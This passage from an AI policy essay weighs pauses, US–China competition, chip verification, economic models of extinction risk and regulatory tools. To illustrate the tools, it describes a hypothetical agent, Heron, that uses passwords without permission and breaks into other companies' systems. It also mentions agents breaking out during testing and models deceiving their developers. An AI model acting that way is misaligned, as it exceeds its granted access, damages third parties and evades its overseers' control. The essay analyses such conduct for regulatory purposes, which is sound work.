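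Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, gives similar figures. If the 60–90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. They also come from the same forecasting model that Gould and Bostock used, so they don't independently confirm the earlier analysis.

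The model assumes that AI will soon greatly speed up AI research, which Google had not yet seen by October. If Google's experience is typical and continues, waiting periods will gain even less time. But they will also be less necessary, because the feedback loop they are meant to slow, in which AI speeds up AI research, will be weak.

### What happens when a pause ends

A pause on training could lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ended, because companies would keep buying chips and looking for better methods in the meantime and could then use everything they had accumulated at once. If chips and methods together tripled the effective computing power available for a model each year, the first model after a two-year pause could use nine times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, the same growth would have come in smaller steps, with a chance to find problems after each.

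Anthropic's delay to pretraining illustrates the weakness of postponing a training run while research continues. Lifland's modelling suggests that a six-week postponement of this kind delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, which would restrict experiments and automated researchers as well as large training runs. A cap would also avoid some of the arguments about whether a particular model is safe enough, which Lifland considers unavoidable when regulators decide case by case. However, it would restrict harmless research too, including some that might make AI safer unless the rules exempted it. Regulators could also lift a pause in stages, allowing somewhat larger models each time the previous ones passed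 their tests. The approval requirement in the Sanders–Casar bill might have this effect, depending on the rules that the new department wrote.

### China and the length of the American lead

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. He also said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead.

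How much this objection matters depends on how long the lead and the slowdown are. Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead and that Chinese companies advance at a steady speed. If the Americans stop completely, China draws level after eight months. If they go at half speed, China draws level after 16 months, during which the Americans have made eight months of progress. Either way, slowing down has gained them eight months. A country that slows down alone can therefore gain only as much time as its lead, unless it is willing to fall behind.

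Export controls on chips might slow China down. If they halved its speed, a complete American stop could last 16 months instead of eight. This is one reason Amodei wants to combine talks with strict export controls. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese companies, which may progress partly by copying American methods and training on the output of American models.

The China objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against Amodei's waiting period, which would use up only a few months of the American lead. The AI Futures Project also uses the objection to argue for an international agreement. Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead is much shorter than that, so in his view a slowdown would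 not be enough without a deal with China.

The group's preferred plan is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

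This plan accounts for the limits of a domestic slowdown, but starting with a pause is risky because it uses up part of the US lead before China has promised anything. Chinese negotiators could also drag out the talks while Chinese companies caught up. The plan's defenders can reply that the United States could end its pause at any time, but that helps only if the government would really do so and the research teams and chip orders were still in place.

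Amodei puts more trust in domestic measures. His November essay argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and it says relatively little about international coordination. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei does not say so. The two sides disagree mostly about how long alignment research will take, and neither can show that its estimate is right.

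### Beijing and the White House

China's foreign ministry criticized the calls for a slowdown. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The Chinese government also described the calls as part of a Cold War playbook.

Amodei's September essay had invited this response. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, and he called for coordination with China while the United States kept restricting China's supply of chips. If China is told that it must never lead, it has little reason to help the United States slow down safely. The reaction is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse an agreement on equal terms.

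Xi Jinping visited Washington in the week the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, and Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraging further cooperation. Sanders urged Trump to go further and negotiate a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement on inspections and basic safety standards. But by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

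Trump prefers to leave safety to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September the heads of six AI companies joined him in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Those steps could reveal whether a company was careless, but because the accord is voluntary, it gives nobody the power to make a company slow down.

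John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that limits on individual companies or countries are unlikely to hold until China, the United States and the leading developers negotiate together. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the rivals eventually began to discuss limits because the consequences had become serious enough. That history suggests that enemies can agree on limits, but that agreement may take a long time. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons came in 1972, more than two decades after the first Soviet nuclear test.

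### Checking compliance through chips and data centres

A slowdown agreement between rivals needs a way to detect cheating. Software is easy to hide, so most verification proposals focus on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity.

Training at the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations can be hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would take about 29 days to reach the threshold and, with cooling and other equipment, would draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Sixteen chips would take about 50 years. A government that knows where the large groups of chips are can therefore concentrate on those and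 ignore nearly everyone else's computers.

Inspectors would have three jobs:

- *Counting the chips.* Manufacturers would report whom they sold chips to, and owners would register them. Inspectors could visit and compare serial numbers.
- *Finding hidden data centres.* Power consumption, building permits and satellite images of cooling equipment can all reveal a large site.
- *Checking what the chips do.* The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Chip time that the records could not explain would be a warning sign.

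In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, published a draft international agreement that relies on similar methods. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Such a low limit would make cheating harder, but would also bring many universities and ordinary businesses under supervision.

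Checking how chips are used is the least developed of the three jobs. Data centres use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run finished ones for customers, so power consumption alone does not show which they are doing. A country could also spread training across several smaller sites, although slow connections between them make this less efficient. Governments would also have to account for the many chips already sold, some of which are untraceable.

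Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take less than a twentieth as many in three years, so a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching the limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would cover more and more computers, or control research into better methods, which is much harder to observe.

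Checking that a company is observing a waiting period requires inspectors inside it, because outsiders cannot tell whether a model is helping customers or designing its successor. The evidence is in the company's access logs and its researchers' daily work, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. This could work for American companies, but China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's evaluators into their laboratories. An international deal would therefore probably have to start with limits on chips and large training runs, even if other limits would slow AI research more precisely.

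### Economic costs and government power

Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman make the fullest case against the ban in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government. They argue that the ban would badly damage innovation, growth, national security and freedom of speech, and that the prison sentences, open-ended pause and new department amount to comprehensive state control of advanced computing.

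Their economic argument starts from the $10.3 trillion projected to be spent on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Such spending has already contributed noticeably to American growth. A halt to larger models would put much of it in doubt, since investors are paying for capacity that they expect better models to fill. The bill would not necessarily end all of it, because data centres also serve users of existing models. A large investment is also not necessarily worth making, particularly if the product might be as dangerous as the bill's sponsors believe. Amodei's essay gives a more personal reason for haste, which is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Economists have tried to weigh such losses formally against the risk of extinction.

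Thierer and Thielman also see a contradiction in Sanders's plans. He has proposed public ownership of half of the big AI companies and a sovereign wealth fund paid for by AI, yet restricting AI would shrink the profits meant to fund both. They suspect that the real purpose is government control. The plans are in tension, but someone might reasonably want to prohibit the most dangerous systems and share the profits from the rest, just as governments tax drug companies and still refuse to approve unsafe drugs.

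The charge of authoritarianism is strongest against the bill's vague parts. A 20-year maximum sentence for knowingly building a machine that could overthrow the government is not obviously excessive. It would be harder to justify if the definition of superintelligence could cover a product already on sale, or if a developer could not know in advance whether a model would have a prohibited capability. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's test for extraordinary measures, the bill acts on anticipated harm, but it goes through the normal lawmaking process and mostly restricts the people who would build the dangerous system. Clearer definitions and a time limit on the pause would answer many objections about state power, though not the economic ones.

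### Whether leading companies would gain

The companies asking for a slowdown are among the leaders in AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing AI development. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a commercial motive, since spending billions racing to build the biggest models may not be the best pitch to investors.

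Amodei partly concedes the point when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead while spending less. Anthropic's voluntary measures do not seem to have worried its investors either. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement, Parekh reports, though other news may have contributed.

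The effect depends on how the rule is designed. A waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back the leader while a company slightly behind can carry on and catch up. A ban on training above a fixed size favours companies that already have larger models, because they can keep selling them, if the law allows it, while newcomers cannot build their own. A licence that only large companies can afford would have a similar effect. Commercial interest is therefore a reason to examine who benefits from each rule, but it does not show that the danger is invented. It is also a poor explanation for Häggström's position, since he has no AI company to protect and wants development to stop altogether.

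## How economists weigh growth against the risk of extinction

If advanced AI would make people richer or help them live longer, slowing it down would delay those benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how high a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for them. His answers range from zero to more than 90 percent depending on his assumptions, which matter more than any single figure.

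### A one-off gamble

Suppose that people have one chance to use advanced AI. With probability 1 − *p*, everyone's consumption (the goods and services they use in a year) rises *g*-fold and stays there. With probability *p*, everyone dies. If people refuse the gamble, consumption stays at its present level, *c*, for ever. Let *u*(*c*) be utility, the wellbeing that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, and count death as zero. The gamble is worth taking when

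(1 − *p*) × *u*(*gc*) > *u*(*c*)

so the highest acceptable risk is

*p* = 1 − *u*(*c*)/*u*(*gc*)

To use this formula, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. A typical American estimate of the value of preventing a death is about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 an average person consumes annually.

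The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called *risk aversion*. At a value of 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At a value of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With today's consumption set at 1, the calculation for a 20-fold rise goes as follows:

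1. Logarithmic utility has the form *u*(*c*) = *k* + ln *c*, where *k* is a constant. An extra 1 percent of consumption adds about 0.01, so a whole year's consumption, valued at that rate, is worth 1. A year of life is worth six times as much, so *u*(1) = 6 and *k* = 6.
2. After the rise, utility is 6 + ln 20, or about 9. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/9, which is one third.
3. With risk aversion of 2, *u*(*c*) = *k* − 1/*c*. An extra 1 percent is again worth about 0.01 at today's consumption, so *u*(1) is again 6, but *k* is now 7.
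4. After the rise, utility is 7 − 1/20, or 6.95. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.95, which is about 14 percent.

The same steps give the highest acceptable risk for other gains:

| Rise in consumption | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 20-fold | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | Any risk short of certain death | 14% | 8% |

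With risk aversion of 2, people's utility is already 6 and can never exceed 7. Becoming 20 times richer would bring it close to 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify only slightly more risk of extinction than a 20-fold increase would. Logarithmic utility, which corresponds to risk aversion of 1, has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in wealth would justify almost any risk. Jones calls that result "unappealing", and economists commonly assume risk aversion above 1.

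### What Jones found

In the paper's simpler model, people choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year of use and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (10 percent divided by 1 percent). The value of a year of life starts at six years' consumption and rises as people get richer.

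In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, people with logarithmic utility should run it for 40 years. They face a one in three chance of extinction over that time, but end up 55 times richer if they survive. People with a risk aversion of 2 should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, neither group should start at all. The recommended period of use therefore depends heavily on the annual risk, and Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

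In the richer model, without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. AI either raises growth to 10 percent or makes consumption infinite immediately, but it carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| What AI brings | Nearly logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
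| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk is well below the 14 percent that is acceptable in the one-off gamble, partly because people who turn down AI still get richer.

Longer lives affect how much risk is acceptable far more than money does. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. According to Jones's formula, with risk aversion of 2, a halved death rate would justify a 26 percent risk of extinction even if AI added nothing to growth. The economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore rests mostly on AI extending lives, and AI would have to do far more than cure a few diseases.

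### Deaths from waiting

These figures compare using AI now with never using it. Only a permanent ban, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence, is a choice between those two. A pause or a waiting period postpones the benefits, so the fair comparison is between the deaths that occur during the wait and the deaths that the extra time prevents.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would halve death rates everywhere, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion, so about a 0.37 percent chance of extinction means as many deaths on average. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points.

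Suppose two people both think a year of safety research would remove a tenth of the risk. One puts the risk at 10 percent, so a year's delay removes one percentage point and is clearly worthwhile. The other puts it at 1 percent, so the delay removes only 0.1 points and causes more deaths than it prevents. A shorter delay can be justified by a smaller reduction in risk. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day waiting period would lead to a delay of 126 days, which would need to reduce the risk by about 0.13 points.

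The threshold of 0.37 points is probably too high. Most people who die in a given year are old, so they lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction would. Cures would also arrive later than the AI because they need trials and factories, and doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a pause. But waiting would do more harm if the AI could end ageing altogether. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that high risks are often worth taking for people now alive. But Bostrom often favours a brief pause just before full deployment, much as a patient might reasonably wait a few months for a safer operation.

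Jones also accepts that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, published online, adds a pause to Jones's model. Its author later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is the better choice in some cases.

A slowdown would also reduce spending on data centres, which Thierer and Thielman regard as a serious cost. The commentator Matthew Yglesias thinks people exaggerate this cost. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), he objects to simply subtracting data-centre construction from economic growth, because the workers and money would otherwise be used elsewhere. This is a good argument about the effects over several years, but a sudden halt could still hurt, since electricians and lenders need time to find other projects.

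### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones accounts for them by discounting the future less. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, this lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 3 percent if AI does not affect death rates, but raises it from 30 percent to 91 percent if AI halves them.

The second result depends on the choice being between AI now and AI never. In the model, refusing AI means that all future generations live shorter lives and the population grows more slowly forever. If a delayed AI would bring the same medical progress later, concern for future people supports caution instead. Suppose that humanity could last another 100,000 years. A ten-year delay would lose at most 0.01 percent of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points.

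Such reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. For this reason, Shulman and Thornley, two researchers who want governments to do more about catastrophes, think democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, already justifies much more spending on prevention.

Jones's models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same risk of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledges that this view would lower the acceptable risk.

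### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer, rather than whether to build it. The paper starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year.

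In the main example, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, although in a third of them the best amount to spend is zero. Giving some weight to future people raises the average to 18.4 percent.

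The paper's inputs do not seem to support spending on this scale. In the main example, spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The formula appears to include ten years of benefits but only one year of cost. With all ten years of cost included, the same assumptions justify no spending unless the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4 percent, and they justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP at a risk of 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

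Smaller sums are easier to defend. Spending one percent of GDP for one year costs about $850 per person, which is worth paying if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. Cheap measures, such as properly isolating hacking tests, might well do that, but nobody has measured how much any of them reduces the risk.

In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points to huge uncertainty about the inputs but praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data. The praise is fair as long as readers use the models to see which assumptions matter. Their input probabilities come mostly from surveys and personal judgement, and the calculations can't make them more accurate.

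*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats the risk as the result of how competing companies balance speed and safety, rather than as a fixed fact about the technology. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on the circumstances. A government that takes today's risk as given may therefore overlook its ability to change that risk.

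### Waiting in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Todd Lensman model an economy in which people can learn more about the danger over time, a possibility that Jones's models leave out. The economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has switched may be unable to go back.

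In their example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without one lowers that chance. It falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. When a disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it and suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

The best policy is to adopt AI first in the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when AI raises growth more because a more powerful technology can do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. Under the paper's formula, the first sectors should switch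 to AI earlier when growth is faster (after about 9 years instead of 18), but the most dangerous ones should wait longer.

These results assume that the damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors where it doesn't, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the harm. A tax could correct this if it reflected the danger in each sector, but a single rate may fail because the sectors where AI is most dangerous to society are not always the ones where companies have the most to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments instead keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

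A weakness of the model is its assumption that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that if people discover harms mainly through use, faster adoption can be better, especially when it is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might speed up learning but note that it might also increase the danger. In separate work, Gans finds that holding companies liable after harm often works better than restricting them in advance. However, liability cannot deter anyone from causing extinction, because no court would be left to impose it.

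The model also concerns the use of AI across the economy, not the development of AI. It gives a good reason to be slow about putting AI in charge of a power grid or a school system, but offers little guidance on dangers that arise during testing, like the break-outs of 2026.

### If AI adds little to growth

Acemoglu is also known for a low estimate of AI's economic benefits. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) put the total productivity gain over ten years at no more than about 0.7 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a far larger gain in their model, which uses a consultancy's forecasts of AI's effect on growth.

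When the gain in Jones's one-off gamble is small, the highest acceptable risk is roughly the gain divided by six, the value of a year of life, whatever the level of risk aversion. A gain of 0.7 percent justifies a risk of at most about 0.12 percent, or 1 in 850. That is lower than even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects somewhat more growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) quotes a summary of a talk in which he argued that AI will raise growth only from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent because of human bottlenecks. In Jones's richer model, with risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, that increase justifies an extinction risk of at most 0.8 percent. Someone who shares Cowen's modest growth forecast but opposes slowing down AI must therefore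 expect a low risk, large gains in health or little safety benefit from delay.

It may be reasonable to believe the risk is low, because an AI too weak to transform the economy is probably also too weak to take over the world. Jones makes the related point that extinction seems most likely in the futures where living standards could rise most. But growth and risk are only loosely connected, since slow adoption can hold back growth without making AI agents less capable.

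Low estimates of the gains from AI may also prove too low. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews research on why the gains from a new technology can take years to show up in statistics. Firms first have to invest in reorganising themselves, and much of that investment goes unmeasured. The paper also lists models whose predictions range from explosive growth to growth held back by bottlenecks, and notes that automating AI research produces an explosion only under demanding conditions.

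Acemoglu has become more worried about AI but does not appear to have published a new estimate. In July 2026 he signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement by more than 200 economists, which warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more concerned about disruption in the near term, though he had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless". He could still expect AI's effects to be small, because the statement he signed is about what could happen.

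### Bets and bond markets

Because the probabilities in these models are guesses, some economists prefer to look at what people do with their money. Cowen argues that anyone who expects an AI catastrophe should bet on a fall in the stock market. *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he helps to run, recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. Most people who worry about AI don't do this, and he suspects that deep down they don't believe things will be so bad.

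Cowen responds to the objection that nobody could spend the winnings from a bet on extinction by arguing that most bad scenarios would include a period of alarm in which prices crash while people are still alive. He is also unimpressed by people who worry about AI and own AI shares, because the shares can earn a normal return even if their owners are wrong about the danger.

Yglesias, in the column that also discusses data centres, replies that he has heard mostly optimistic investment advice from people worried about AI safety. For example, they told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he made money by doing so. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and see some chance that it then kills everyone, but for an investor the power matters more than the risk of extinction. The opposing bet would be that AI is a bubble. Yglesias concedes that it is a little embarrassing for the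 worriers that their financial forecasts look so much like those of AI optimists.

People who don't buy options that pay out in a crash may still sincerely fear an AI disaster, so unbought options are weak evidence. Suppose a one-year option costs $1,000 and pays $50,000 in a crash, and other investors put the chance of a crash at 2 percent, which makes the price fair. Someone who adds half a percentage point for an AI disaster expects to get back $1,250. That is a decent bet, but the expected profit disappears if the seller charges 25 percent more than the fair price, and the option still loses money in most years. Other choices, such as Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic before his shares vested, are stronger evidence of what someone believes.

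Interest rates offer another test. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders must then offer savers a higher return. In the standard formula,

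real rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + risk aversion × growth rate

If people discount the future by 1 percent a year, growth is 2 percent and utility is logarithmic, the real interest rate is 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, would raise the rate to 31 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly mistaken.

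Interest rates are a fairly strong test of explosive growth but a poor test of extinction risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade adds only about one percentage point to interest rates, and many other things can move them by that much. When Halperin discussed the subject again in March 2026, the question was still why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

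*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. In the standard model, lower yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, had become less likely. Neither is an obvious reaction to a better AI model, so this newer evidence makes bond yields harder to interpret.

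*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron with Hanno Lustig, offers a more natural explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer and investors accept a lower return on it. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion. This assumes that Congress would not repeat what it did in the early 2000s, when it gave extra revenue away in tax cuts.

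Theory does not settle the matter either. The financial news site Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca. In one, the prospect of AI replacing human labour drives interest rates up as people race to invest. In the other, rates fall almost to zero even though growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but their data cannot show whether investors expect it to go well.

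## Testing, licensing and liability for AI developers

Economic models and bond prices can't show how dangerous a particular AI system is. Short of a pause, governments can require someone to assess the danger, or make the developer pay if the system causes harm. Their four main tools are disclosure, independent testing, licensing (approval before release) and liability for harm. Most existing laws combine several of these.

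### One model, four tools

In a hypothetical case, a company called Northgate trains a frontier model, Heron, to work as an agent for businesses. In about one task in a thousand, Heron gets round an obstacle by using passwords without permission. Northgate's researchers have seen this twice and think they have fixed it. Four months after release, Heron runs out of storage while moving a customer's files. It breaks into 40 other companies' systems to find more, and does $30 million of damage before anyone stops it.

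Disclosure rules would make Northgate publish its safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents. Customers who read about the two password cases could limit Heron's access, and rival companies could check their own models for the same fault, though publication alone wouldn't make Heron safer. An employee who knew of a third case could show that the report was false. However, outsiders would learn only what Northgate looked for and admitted.

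Independent testing reduces that dependence. If outside evaluators give Heron 300 tasks in a sealed environment, and the fault appears once in 1,000 tasks, they have a 26 percent chance of seeing it. They would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance. Once Heron does a million tasks a day for customers, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day. Evaluators can improve their chances by designing tasks that make the fault more likely, for example by blocking the permitted route and leaving a password in plain view.

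Evaluators who find the fault may have no power to stop the release, whereas licensing gives officials that power. A licensing law must also set the burden of proof. If Northgate must show that Heron is safe enough, two unexplained cases may keep it off the market, but if the government must show that Heron is dangerous, Heron will probably go on sale. Approval before release comes too late to stop a model from breaking out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

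The prospect of liability can change a company's decisions before any harm occurs. Suppose Northgate could have spent $2 million on a monitor that cut the chance of the $30 million accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. The monitor would prevent $2.4 million of expected damage, so a company that expected to pay for all the damage would buy it. If some victims never find out who broke in and Northgate expects to pay only half, its expected saving falls to $1.2 million and it has no financial reason to buy the monitor. Liability is also a weaker incentive when the damage could exceed what the company owns, because a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that even if its model does $1 trillion of damage.

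### What developers must already do

*SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a state legislative analysis, describes an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before release. It would also have created a new agency and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

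California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, relies mainly on disclosure and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

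New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires official approval. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus around this approach, in which companies write and publish safety plans.

The state laws define an incident narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Northgate might therefore never have to report Heron's break-in, because nobody was hurt and Heron did not deceive Northgate. A June 2026 federal draft dropped the requirement of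 actual harm but left out deception. A better definition would include unauthorised break-ins and deception, since reporting is meant to help people learn from failures before anyone is killed.

The European Union goes further. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which requires them to send regulators a safety report on each model and, with some exceptions, to use outside evaluators.

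These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Developers still don't need permission to release a model. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

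### Licensing without a licensing law

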